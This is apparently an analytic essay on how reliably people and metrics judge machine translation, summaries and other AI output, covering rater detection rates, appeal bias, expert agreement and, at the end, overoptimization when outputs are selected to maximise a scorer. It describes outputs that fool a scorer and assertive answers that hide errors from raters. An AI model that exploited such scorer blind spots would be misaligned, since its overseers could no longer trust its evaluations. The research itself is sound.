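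Seeing several translations together can also bias the scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen. That difference is negligible compared with most gaps between systems, but it matters for a gap as small as the one between Gemini and Algharb. Grouping translations at random spreads the penalty fairly evenly across systems.

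### The 2026 campaign

WMT adopted contrastive ESA for its 2026 campaign, and Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Dynamic" refers to WMT's plan to show raters the weaker systems less and less often as the campaign went on, which leaves more of the budget for close comparisons at the top. Raters then see strong systems alongside other strong ones more often, which may lower the strong systems' scores by a fraction of a point. Systems are also rated on different passages, so their raw averages are not directly comparable.

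Kanojia and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing their machine-made references with the leading systems on the same passages. The raters easily told strong translations from middling ones. On spoken material, references from smaller open models scored 24 points below the leaders, while those from the two strongest models in the pool were indistinguishable from the leaders. Their 2-point margin over all material implies that the six leading systems were at most about 4 points apart on those passages.

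The leading systems' average scores are close, and a ceiling on the scale doesn't explain why. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82 to 83, and even a score of 85 on the contrastive scale allows minor inaccuracies or awkward phrasing. The raters found faults to a similar extent in each leading system. Only human translations made from scratch averaged higher, but they covered too few language pairs for a general comparison.

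### Skill, attention and time

The in-house raters in the Russian study are the best evidence about why WMT's raters marked so few errors. They weren't required to have translation experience, yet they marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters and almost as many major errors as the experts. Most of that increase can't have required rare skill. Closer attention and clearer guidance are more likely causes, since the in-house raters' instructions included examples of major and minor errors specific to Russian. These raters also saw all eight translations at once, but the Japanese experiment gives no reason to think that this increases the number of marks.

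The effect of time is harder to separate from that of attention. WMT's raters spent roughly 52 seconds for each error they marked, the in-house raters about 44, and those in the large Japanese test between 35 and 42. These similar rates suggest that people may take longer because they notice more errors, in which case forcing careless raters to slow down would achieve little. RATE's experts spent about 81 seconds per error, partly because their protocol required a type, a finer severity rating and a comment for each one, but the extra time may also have helped them find subtler errors. An experiment that gave the same raters different time limits would settle this. Popov and colleagues wanted the same people to use every protocol but could not afford it.

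Skill seems to matter most for minor errors, which account for almost all of the experts' advantage over the in-house group and most of the difference between the leading systems. More ratings from less skilled people don't appear to make up for the lack of skill. When two more in-house raters scored every passage, the average scores moved slightly closer to the experts' ranking but didn't separate the systems into any more groups.

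For now, professional raters are limited mainly by attention, and easy texts make this worse. Skill matters more as the remaining errors get subtler. Organisers can get better ratings by spending more. RATE's experts took about two and a half times as long per passage as the in-house raters and earned twice as much per hour, so each passage cost roughly five times as much. Even with that budget, raters cannot settle whether Dubformer's more accurate translation is better than a human's more fluent one, because the answer depends on what the reader needs.

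## What summarization shows about references and raters

Researchers have long scored automatic summaries much as they scored translations, by comparing them with a human reference, so we can use summarization to check which findings about translation metrics apply more widely. The standard metric, ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

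A translator has to convey everything in the source, whereas the writer of a summary also chooses what to leave out. Even a program that only copies three sentences from a 30-sentence article can make 4,060 different selections. Most would be poor summaries, but several may be equally good and have few words in common. Closeness to one reference should therefore be an even weaker sign of quality than in translation.

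### Metrics on high-scoring summaries

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, tested whether metrics that agree about average summaries also agree about very good ones. The available human ratings dated from 2008 and 2009, and newer systems wrote better summaries than most of the ones rated. Peyrard generated about 1,760 summaries per topic with a search algorithm that maximized the score on one of five metrics at a time. The high-scoring set was the summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric. Kendall's tau between pairs of metrics averaged 0.63 on the older, human-rated summaries and −0.06 on the high-scoring ones.

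Peyrard's selection method probably caused part of this fall. A summary entered the high-scoring set if it scored highly on even one metric, so the set contains many summaries that do well on one metric and badly on the others.

Peyrard argued that range restriction was not the cause, because the two sets covered similar shares of the full range of scores. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, checked this by dividing the range into thirds. On Peyrard's own data, tau between six metrics averaged 0.67 over the full range, but 0.28 in the bottom third, 0.36 in the middle and 0.40 at the top. On a second dataset, the averages for the same thirds were 0.39, 0.47 and 0.37. Metrics disagreed within any narrow range, and it made little difference whether the summaries in that range were good or bad, much as Mathur and colleagues had found for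 translation systems. Neither summarization study had human ratings of the high-scoring summaries, so neither could show which metric was right.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compares ROUGE with two collections of human ratings, covering 16 and 25 systems. Over all pairs of systems, tau between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings was 0.45 in one collection and 0.73 in the other. Among pairs less than half a ROUGE point apart, tau was 0.08 and 0.00, about what guessing would give.

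These estimates are rough, since only about 24 pairs in the first collection were that close. But recent papers had reported improvements of this size, half a point on average, on the most common test set.

### Poor references and better summaries

Most of this research relied on two datasets whose references come from news websites. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights that accompany an article. XSum uses the opening of a BBC article as the summary of the rest. Journalists wrote these references for other purposes, and large language models soon produced summaries that readers preferred to them.

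*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems on 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarise the article in a given number of sentences. BRIO had trained on the references of each dataset, and T0 had trained on many tasks, including summarising articles from these two datasets. Three crowd workers per article chose the best and worst summaries, based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. The ROUGE scores come from 500 older articles per dataset.

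| | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice for best, CNN | 58% | 36% | 8% |
| Majority choice for best, BBC | 57% | 20% | 30% |
| ROUGE-L, CNN | 24.7 | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| ROUGE-L, XSum (BBC) | 20.6 | 41.0 | 35.8 |

ROUGE ranked the readers' favourite last on both, apparently because the other two systems had learned to imitate the references. T0 outscored GPT-3 on the three datasets T0 had trained on, but scored slightly lower on a fourth that it had not trained on (21.4 against 22.2). In the model of closeness to a reference, such training raises m, the chance of choosing the same wording as the reference, whether or not it improves the summary.

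Metrics that score without a reference also failed to reproduce the readers' ranking. Some of them had learned from the same references what a correct summary looks like. But length may explain part of the readers' preference. GPT-3's summaries of CNN articles averaged about 68 words, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate the references as well as the output of language models. The table compares the references with GPT-3 summaries written from an instruction alone. It also gives the correlation (Kendall's tau) between ROUGE-L and the human ratings across all the systems tested. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that raters considered supported by the article. Raters scored the other two qualities from 1 to 5.

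| | References | GPT-3 | ROUGE-L and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 3.20 | 4.15 | 0.48 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 3.94 | 4.60 | 0.72 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.97 | −0.27 |
| XSum, coherence | 4.13 | 4.41 | 0.71 |
| XSum, relevance | 3.00 | 4.28 | 0.30 |

Raters considered only 37% of the XSum references faithful, presumably because the references are the openings of news articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The references were coherent, though, and ROUGE scores on XSum agreed with raters' judgments of coherence but not of faithfulness.

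The systems also reproduced this fault. When GPT-3 was given five XSum references as examples, the faithfulness of its summaries fell from 0.97 to 0.77, and two systems trained on XSum scored 0.57 and 0.58. The model predicts reversal under similar conditions, when a reference is often wrong and weaker systems share its mistakes.

The correlation of −0.27 is weak evidence by itself. With 17 systems, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in eight. But Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to write new reference summaries for 50 articles from each dataset. Against the new XSum summaries, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness became clearly positive. Better references therefore improved the metric, at least as a measure of faithfulness.

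### Differences in taste

Better references did not settle whether people or GPT-3 wrote better summaries. Zhang and colleagues had six annotators compare 100 pairs of summaries, one by a person and one by GPT-3, without knowing which was which. Both kinds averaged just over 50 words. As a group, the annotators preferred each kind equally often. Their agreement on which summary was better overall was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), but they agreed more on which contained more facts (0.32).

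The two kinds of summary were easy to tell apart, although this result resembles the loss of resolution in translation. The passages that GPT-3 copied from the article averaged 12 words, against 2 for the freelance writers. Individual annotators also had stable preferences, some for the writers and some for GPT-3. Readers with opposite tastes can produce the same even split as readers who are guessing.

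For example, in the study by Goyal and colleagues, BRIO's summary of an article about mortgages gave the exact rate, 5.09%. GPT-3's summary left out the figure and explained that the central bank had been raising interest rates to control inflation. A reader shopping for a mortgage may prefer BRIO's summary, and someone following the economy may prefer GPT-3's. GPT-3 won the overall vote, but the three raters unanimously chose its summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles. In each dataset, the runner-up received at least one vote for best summary on more than 60% of the articles.

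A translation has less room for such differences because the source fixes the content. A missing clause is an error for every reader. A summary has no single correct selection of content, so some disagreement between raters reflects taste rather than a rater's failure. Asking the same person to judge again after a delay helps separate taste from guessing, since of the two, only taste should persist. But a rater who never checks facts will also be consistent, so a stable preference does not prove good judgment.

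When tastes differ, adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how many readers prefer each style, but the winner still depends on which readers the organisers recruit. A company comparing chatbots would learn more from separate results for each kind of user than from one average.

### Crowd workers, experts and the source

Taste explains only some of the disagreement between raters. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five crowd workers and three experts rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated.

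Random noise alone can't explain this, because the crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first (alpha of 0.49 against 0.41). The crowd seems to have shared a different standard from the experts'. One system wrote of a palace guard's fall that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary 2.0 out of 5 for consistency, and the crowd gave it 3.4. A clear and accurate summary of the same story got 5.0 from the experts and only 3.8 from the crowd.

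The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 only after a round in which they could see one another's scores. Two of the experts had published research on summarization and the third had written a thesis on it, but none was an editor. According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), most such studies use "expert" in this sense, and newer benchmarks mostly use crowd workers because they are faster. In one project, a crowd supplied 7,000 ratings in a day, while three students took about ten days to supply 4,200.

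*LongEval* (2023) offers a cleaner comparison because the researchers planted the errors and knew the right answers. Crowd workers with good approval records classified 62% of the test items correctly, and freelancers with professional writing experience classified 90% correctly. Guessing on these yes-or-no items would give about 50% if the two answers were equally common.

The crowd may have done poorly partly because raters judge a summary mostly by how it reads. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had crowd workers rate summaries by 12 systems once without the article and once with it. The systems' average scores in the two conditions correlated at 0.93. Both sets of scores also correlated with summary length, at 0.83 and 0.88.

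The workers may still have read the article, since people who have read it also value clear writing and plenty of detail. But individual ratings suggest that the article had limited influence. Among four workers whom Liu and colleagues examined more closely, a worker's scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' scores with the article. GPT-3 had the highest average in both conditions, so its popularity in other studies may come partly from preferences that have little to do with the source.

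To get more objective ratings, Liu and colleagues split each reference summary into single facts and asked crowd workers only whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. Agreement rose to 0.76, compared with 0.22 when workers rated a whole summary against the article. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from asking such a broad question.

However, the narrower question again depends on a reference. The facts came from CNN/DailyMail highlights, which the same pool of workers had rated below every system's summaries in the comparison that included GPT-3. GPT-3's summaries contained 27% of the facts and BRIO's contained 43%, although the workers preferred GPT-3's. Workers can agree almost perfectly on whether a summary contains a fact even if that fact didn't belong in the reference.

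### Errors that human labels miss

Checking a summary against its source article avoids this dependence on the reference. Judging whether the article supports a statement is also rarely a matter of taste, so a missed error is the rater's mistake. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found many such mistakes in the human labels used to test automatic checkers.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a recheck of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their articles. A language model proposed errors, and human annotators accepted or rejected them, confirming errors in 128 of the summaries. Across the whole dataset, this raised the number of known errors by 31%.

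*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with each other but not with the human label. When both models reported an error in a summary labeled consistent, two adjudicators sided with the models in 43 of 44 cases. Most of those 44 were SummEval summaries to which all three experts had given full marks for consistency. When both models found no error in a summary labeled inconsistent, the adjudicators sided with them in 27 of 40 cases.

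The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons but none for the human labels. That probably made the models more persuasive. Still, a reported error comes with a passage that a reader can check, so the 43 cases are better evidence than the 27.

People may miss errors partly because they judge a summary as a whole. Strictly, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human raters apply this rule. Five language models judged each sentence separately. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence scores than with the lowest score for all five models. On the other two, this was true for only three of the five.

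These correlations are hard to interpret because they use the lowest score, and a single mistake by the model can determine it. A model that misjudges one sentence in ten would wrongly reject about a third of perfect summaries of three or four sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou checked that the models' error rates were low enough for their test, but a manual review gives more direct evidence. In summaries that people had labelled faithful, a reviewer confirmed errors in 61 of the 78 sentences that all five models had rejected. Some of these errors were leftover website text, which raters may have deliberately ignored.

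Automatic checkers can do better than ordinary annotators on some narrow tasks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared both with an expert auditor on 522 customer support cases. GPT-4o matched the auditor more closely than the majority verdict of three human passes did on almost every measure, and it worked about 15 times faster.

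Finding the exact location of an error is harder for both people and models. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the overlap between two people's error marks ranged from 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the set of summaries and the rule for counting a match. The overlap between either person's marks and those of the model Gemma 3 was lower, at 0.04 to 0.23. Much stronger models existed by late 2026, but their progress is hard to measure with human labels that omit errors.

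### Summaries of whole books

A careful rater can read a news article in a few minutes and check a summary of it, but a novel takes many hours to read. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Five language models each summarised 26 books from 2023 and 2024, which they were unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 single claims, and a reader of the book judged each claim and quoted evidence where possible.

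The work cost $5,200 in total and took about 11 hours per book, or more than five minutes per claim, even for people who knew the story and had the text in front of them. Refuting about half of the false claims required indirect reasoning, such as inferring a character's feelings from several scenes. The readers still separated the models clearly, judging 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus to be faithful, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and 69% for Mixtral.

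Automatic checking worked poorly on these books in 2024. The best method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time. On seven of the shorter books, its F1 score for detecting false claims was 58.2 out of 100. F1 combines the share of false claims that a checker flags with the share of flagged claims that are false. If the two shares were equal, the checker would have missed about four in ten false claims, and about four in ten of the claims it flagged would have been true.

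The readers also noticed problems that checking individual claims can't reveal. All the models left out important events, details or themes, and even the strongest gave too much space to the end of the book. Every claim in such a summary can be true, and someone who hasn't read the book can't tell what is missing.

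## Which errors raters miss when the work exceeds their ability

People increasingly rate AI output they can't fully check, much as someone who hasn't read a novel can't tell what a summary of it leaves out. A medical answer, a legal memo or a mathematical proof can contain errors that only a specialist would recognise. Like WMT's English–Russian raters, people can miss most errors and still rank systems correctly, if they miss about the same share of each system's errors.

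### A model of missed errors

Suppose an answer contains N errors and a rater notices each one with probability d, the detection rate. On average, the rater notices N × d errors. If d is the same for every system, these average counts are too low but still put the systems in the right order. But d may well fall as systems improve, because the errors that remain tend to be subtle. The table shows two comparisons.

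| | True errors (N) | Detection rate (d) | Perceived errors (N × d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| New system | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| System P | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| System Q | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rater correctly ranks the new system above the old one but overestimates its quality. Errors seem to have fallen by 83% when they fell by 60%, and the new system seems to make one error per answer when it makes four. The overestimate could mislead someone deciding whether to use the answers unchecked.

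P makes twice as many errors as Q, but P's errors are so hard to notice that Q looks two and a half times worse.

In general, the worse system looks better when

d(worse) / d(better) < N(better) / N(worse)

If one system makes twice as many errors as another, raters will find fewer errors in its work only if they detect them at less than half the rate. If it makes only 10% more errors, a detection rate about 9% lower is enough. The closer two systems are in their number of errors, the smaller the difference in detection rate needed to reverse their ranking.

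A low detection rate also causes problems when it is the same for both systems. If d is 0.1 for both P and Q, a rater would notice no error in either answer in 53% of comparisons (0.9⁶), and would have to choose between them on some other basis.

### When appeal decides the vote

A second model describes that choice. Let V be the difference in visible quality between answers A and B, meaning the part of quality that the rater can detect. Let S be the difference in surface appeal, which covers whatever raters like regardless of whether the content is right, such as a confident tone, neat formatting or a long row of citations. The chance that the rater prefers A is then

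P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V + S))

Suppose A is the better answer but B has more appeal, so that S is −0.5.

| Visible advantage of A (V) | Chance that the rater prefers A |
|---|---|
| 3 | 92% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0 | 38% |

Appeal hardly affects the vote when the visible difference between answers is large, but decides it when that difference is small. The visible difference can shrink because the answers have become equally good, in which case little is lost, or because the remaining differences have become too hard to see. The votes look the same in both cases. Across many systems, appeal reverses the ranking only if worse systems tend to be more appealing, which training on raters' votes could cause.

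Studies of citations show that how much an answer's appeal sways a vote depends on who is voting. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes between chatbots that search the web. Supporting citations raised an answer's chances of winning (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. On a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) found that users, who probably knew the literature better, rewarded supporting citations and penalised irrelevant ones.

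*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found more careful voters, who preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations and penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. But a reader can spot such a mismatch without opening any source, so this is weaker evidence that the voters checked what the sources said.

Even specialists don't always check citations. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answers questions about research papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check whether its citations were correct.

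Citations can also sway doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, those who saw no support in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported the assistant kept it in only 8 of 23.

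The citations were not randomly assigned, so part of this gap may have another cause. Physicians who already doubted their answer may have been quicker to see support for a different one. The assistant also ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is much weaker than the leading models. Still, trusting the citations was reasonable, because the assistant was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support and on 65.8% of the others. Raters learn to rely on such a cue because it usually works, and that makes them less likely to notice when it fails.

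### What untrained raters notice

Researchers noticed early on that untrained readers pay more attention to form than to content. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August et al., 2021), 780 crowd workers each read five short passages and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than chance. In a sample of explanations from the GPT-3 group, comments about form, such as spelling and style, were almost twice as common as comments about content. The best of three short training exercises raised accuracy only to 55%.

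Recognising whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a different skill from judging its quality, and GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the finding about the workers' confidence is more lasting than the one about their accuracy. They called about half of their answers definite for both GPT-2 and GPT-3, even though they could no longer tell GPT-3's text from human writing. Asking raters how confident they are may therefore not reveal when the work exceeds their ability.

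*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides figures we can use in the error model. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, then asked crowd workers whether each response contained a factual error. They told the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

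| Instruction to the model | Responses with an error, crowd | Responses with an error, researchers | Crowd's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

The last column is a rough estimate of d. It falls from 0.57 for cautious responses to 0.09 for assertive ones. The ranking also reverses, as it does for systems P and Q, with the crowd finding the fewest errors in the assertive responses and the researchers finding the most.

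The crowd's share would overstate d if some of the errors the workers marked were false alarms. The researchers' percentages are also imprecise, because they are based on only about 50 to 60 responses per instruction, and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the crowd missed most errors and that an assertive tone made it miss more. Inattention probably doesn't explain the missed errors, because in an earlier part of the study, the same kind of workers gave the lower rating to a response written for a different question more than 97% of the time.

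Combining ratings can hide errors too. Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict among four workers. If each worker has a 20% chance of noticing an error, at least one of the four notices it 59% of the time, but the majority verdict includes it only about 10% of the time (counting a tie as half). Majority voting removes careless marks, but when each worker's chance of noticing an error is below one half, it also removes errors that only a careful minority caught.

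Even errors that raters notice may do little to change their overall preference. When Hosking and colleagues compared marked errors with quality scores from a separate group of workers, refusals to answer lowered the scores most, and factual errors lowered them far less.

### The gap between experts and other skilled people

Crowd workers have little time or incentive to investigate, so their results may understate what non-experts can do. The GPQA benchmark gives a better measure of the gap in expertise. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not easily reveal the answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, despite unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question. Experts who held or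 were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If people who didn't know an answer guessed evenly among the options, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Suppose a rater has to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to such a question, and can tell which is correct only by solving the question. Non-experts would choose correctly 56% of the time and experts 77%. The non-experts' votes would be close to random, and a slight difference in how appealing the two answers are could influence those votes more than the raters' knowledge does.

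This calculation probably exaggerates the problem. The writers chose questions that a web search can't answer, so the gap should be smaller on most questions people ask a chatbot. The calculation also assumes that judging an answer is as hard as producing one, which is often false.

### Professionals judging professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare unlabeled AI work with a human colleague's work on 220 realistic tasks. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random. If one piece of work in each pair was truly better and the graders made independent mistakes, each grader picked the better one about 82% of the time.

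The graders agreed often enough for their grades to rank systems over many tasks, unless most of them overlooked the same errors, which would also raise their agreement. They agreed less about stronger models, whose work was harder to tell apart from a professional's.

Experts can still separate some frontier models clearly. *EuroExec* (2026) reports that experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating answers to 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe. Their average ratings on a five-point scale were 4.14 for Claude Fable 5, 3.91 for GPT-5.5 and 3.41 for GLM-5.2. Even the best models solved barely half of the questions, while human experts solved over 90%. Raters may favour answers written in their own profession's style, but the gap is large, and experts can still see the errors in work like this.

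Agreement varies widely with how graders work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, lists a benchmark on which two attorneys agreed with a kappa of 0.64. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who graded answers issue by issue reached an alpha of 0.87. The tasks and statistics differ, but a detailed checklist probably helps, as it did when crowd workers looked for single facts in summaries. As with the summaries, though, the checklist may omit the issue that the answer gets wrong.

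Specialists may disagree about which statements they can check. For *HERA* (2026), two experts graded 212 items drawn from the claims of an AI agent that measures quantum devices. One expert judged 24 items unverifiable and the other judged 51, but they agreed on only 8, when random picks would have overlapped on about 6. The first expert had marked 32 of the second expert's 51 as correct. On the 145 items that both considered verifiable, they gave the same grade 65% of the time. With only two experts, we can't tell whether one was too trusting or the other too strict.

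Even answer keys written by experts contain many mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by the research group Epoch AI of FrontierMath, a set of 350 advanced mathematics problems. After an AI-assisted check flagged possible errors, people reviewed the problems and confirmed errors in 42% of them, so a model could previously have lost points for a correct answer.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

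One reply to these results is that judging work usually takes less skill than doing it. The GDPval graders needed 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of AI work, while a professional needed 404 minutes to do the task. A rater may therefore be able to judge an answer they could not have produced.

The reply is strongest when the work comes with a short, decisive check. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). The example was extremely hard to find, but checking it only requires calculating one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Other researchers verified it with a proof-checking program within a day.

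Most proofs have no such shortcut, but experts can still judge them much faster than they could write them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 resulting proofs at a two-day meeting, with two or three referees per proof. The editors accepted 17 proofs as flawless or in need of minor revisions, asked for major revisions to 3 and rejected 19. The referees mostly agreed. One of the problems had taken its two contributors four to five months of serious effort.

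The referees' reports also suggest how a less expert reader would have judged the proofs. The AI systems tended to treat the routine parts of a proof in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest step. One rejected proof was "generally lucid and readable" but lacked its most crucial step. Another relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. A third applied a known result everywhere, although it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. In each case, a reader who judged by the care taken over the routine parts would have overrated the proof.

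Experts find it easier to judge whether a proof succeeds than to say why it fails. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several graders independently scored AI solutions to 43 research-level questions from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point of each other in 89.6%, but agreed less about what kinds of errors the solutions contained.

Judging work can also take too long even when it is easier than doing it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, about half of them unverified at the time. Liu notes that OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error and revised fourteen. A checking program by Liu's collaborators found mistakes that OpenAI's model had missed in 11 of the company's preprints. First Proof now takes the burden of reading into account. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof in First Proof's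 third batch could score below zero, the score for a blank page.

Computer-checked proofs remove much of this burden. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. The program Lean checks every step, so people only have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People can still disagree about that, as when critics of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations questioned whether its formal statement captured the informal one.

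Software falls in between, because tests catch some errors automatically and people have to find the rest by reading. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs, some that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged and others that were discovered only afterwards. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Another reviewer could therefore find most of the missed bugs, although the lower figure suggests that they were somewhat harder to find.

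People often don't check the work at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review of any kind, and only about 16% had one from a person. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. But if nobody reads a change, people catch none of its errors, even those that would have been easy to spot.

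Judging work is therefore easier than doing it when a short check can show whether the work is correct, or when the judge knows which step is hard. The advantage is much smaller when the judge has to notice what is missing, as in rating summaries of novels.

### Matters of taste

Another reply is that raters can't be wrong on some questions, because their preferences define quality. If most people enjoy one poem more than another, no hidden fact about the poems makes them wrong. The model of appeal fails in such cases because appeal is part of the quality.

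Most professional work combines presentation and content. The GDPval graders considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model overall and did particularly well on appearance, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. A single win rate can't separate how much of a model's lead comes from the look of its slides and how much from the accuracy of its numbers. A lead due to appearance doesn't necessarily mean the graders were misled, since a client may have good reason to want clear slides.

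One way to separate taste from error is to ask whether raters would change their minds if they knew more. A rater who prefers a warmer tone will probably still prefer it after a full explanation, but one who chose a confident answer would probably drop it on learning that its central fact was wrong. In the second case, the first vote didn't express what the rater wanted. However, someone has to find the error before the rater can reconsider.

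Votes also don't show how serious an error is. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's. The experts most often judged the model's work usable but not as good, and in 23% of ratings they preferred it. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. A win rate counts a catastrophic failure and an unattractive layout equally, as one loss each.

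## What happens when systems are trained to please the scorer

Developers use scores to rank finished systems, to choose among a system's candidate outputs, and to train the system itself. The last two uses make the scorer's mistakes more harmful, because selecting for high scores favors outputs the scorer overrates as well as outputs that are good. Overoptimization means optimizing a score so far that it keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

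### What the highest score selects

Suppose a system writes several translations of a passage and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The translations' quality averages 70 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Each score is the translation's quality plus a random error that has the same standard deviation and is unrelated to quality, so scores correlate with quality at 0.71. The table gives averages over many passages.

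| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality if 1 candidate in 100 fools the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| 8 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 87.7 | 78.9 | 60.6 |
| 1,000 | 92.9 | 81.5 | 51 |

Quality and error vary equally here, so each contributes half of the rise in the score. With 100 candidates, the highest-scoring one seems 17.7 points better than an average translation but is only 8.9 points better. Random error of this kind inflates the score, but choosing the top scorer still improves quality, and choosing from more candidates improves it further.

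The last column adds a rare flaw: each candidate has a 1% chance of having a quality of only 50 but a score of 99. An ordinary check on randomly chosen translations would barely reveal this, because the scorer would still rank about 73.5% of pairs correctly, down from 75%. But a set of 100 candidates contains the flaw 63% of the time, and the flawed candidate nearly always gets the highest score. A team that went from 8 candidates to 100 would get higher scores but translations that were 12.5 points worse. A scorer can therefore be accurate enough to measure ordinary output and still fail as a target for optimization.

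### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation teams routinely select outputs by quality-estimation reranking. The system samples several candidates, a metric scores each one against the source, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score.

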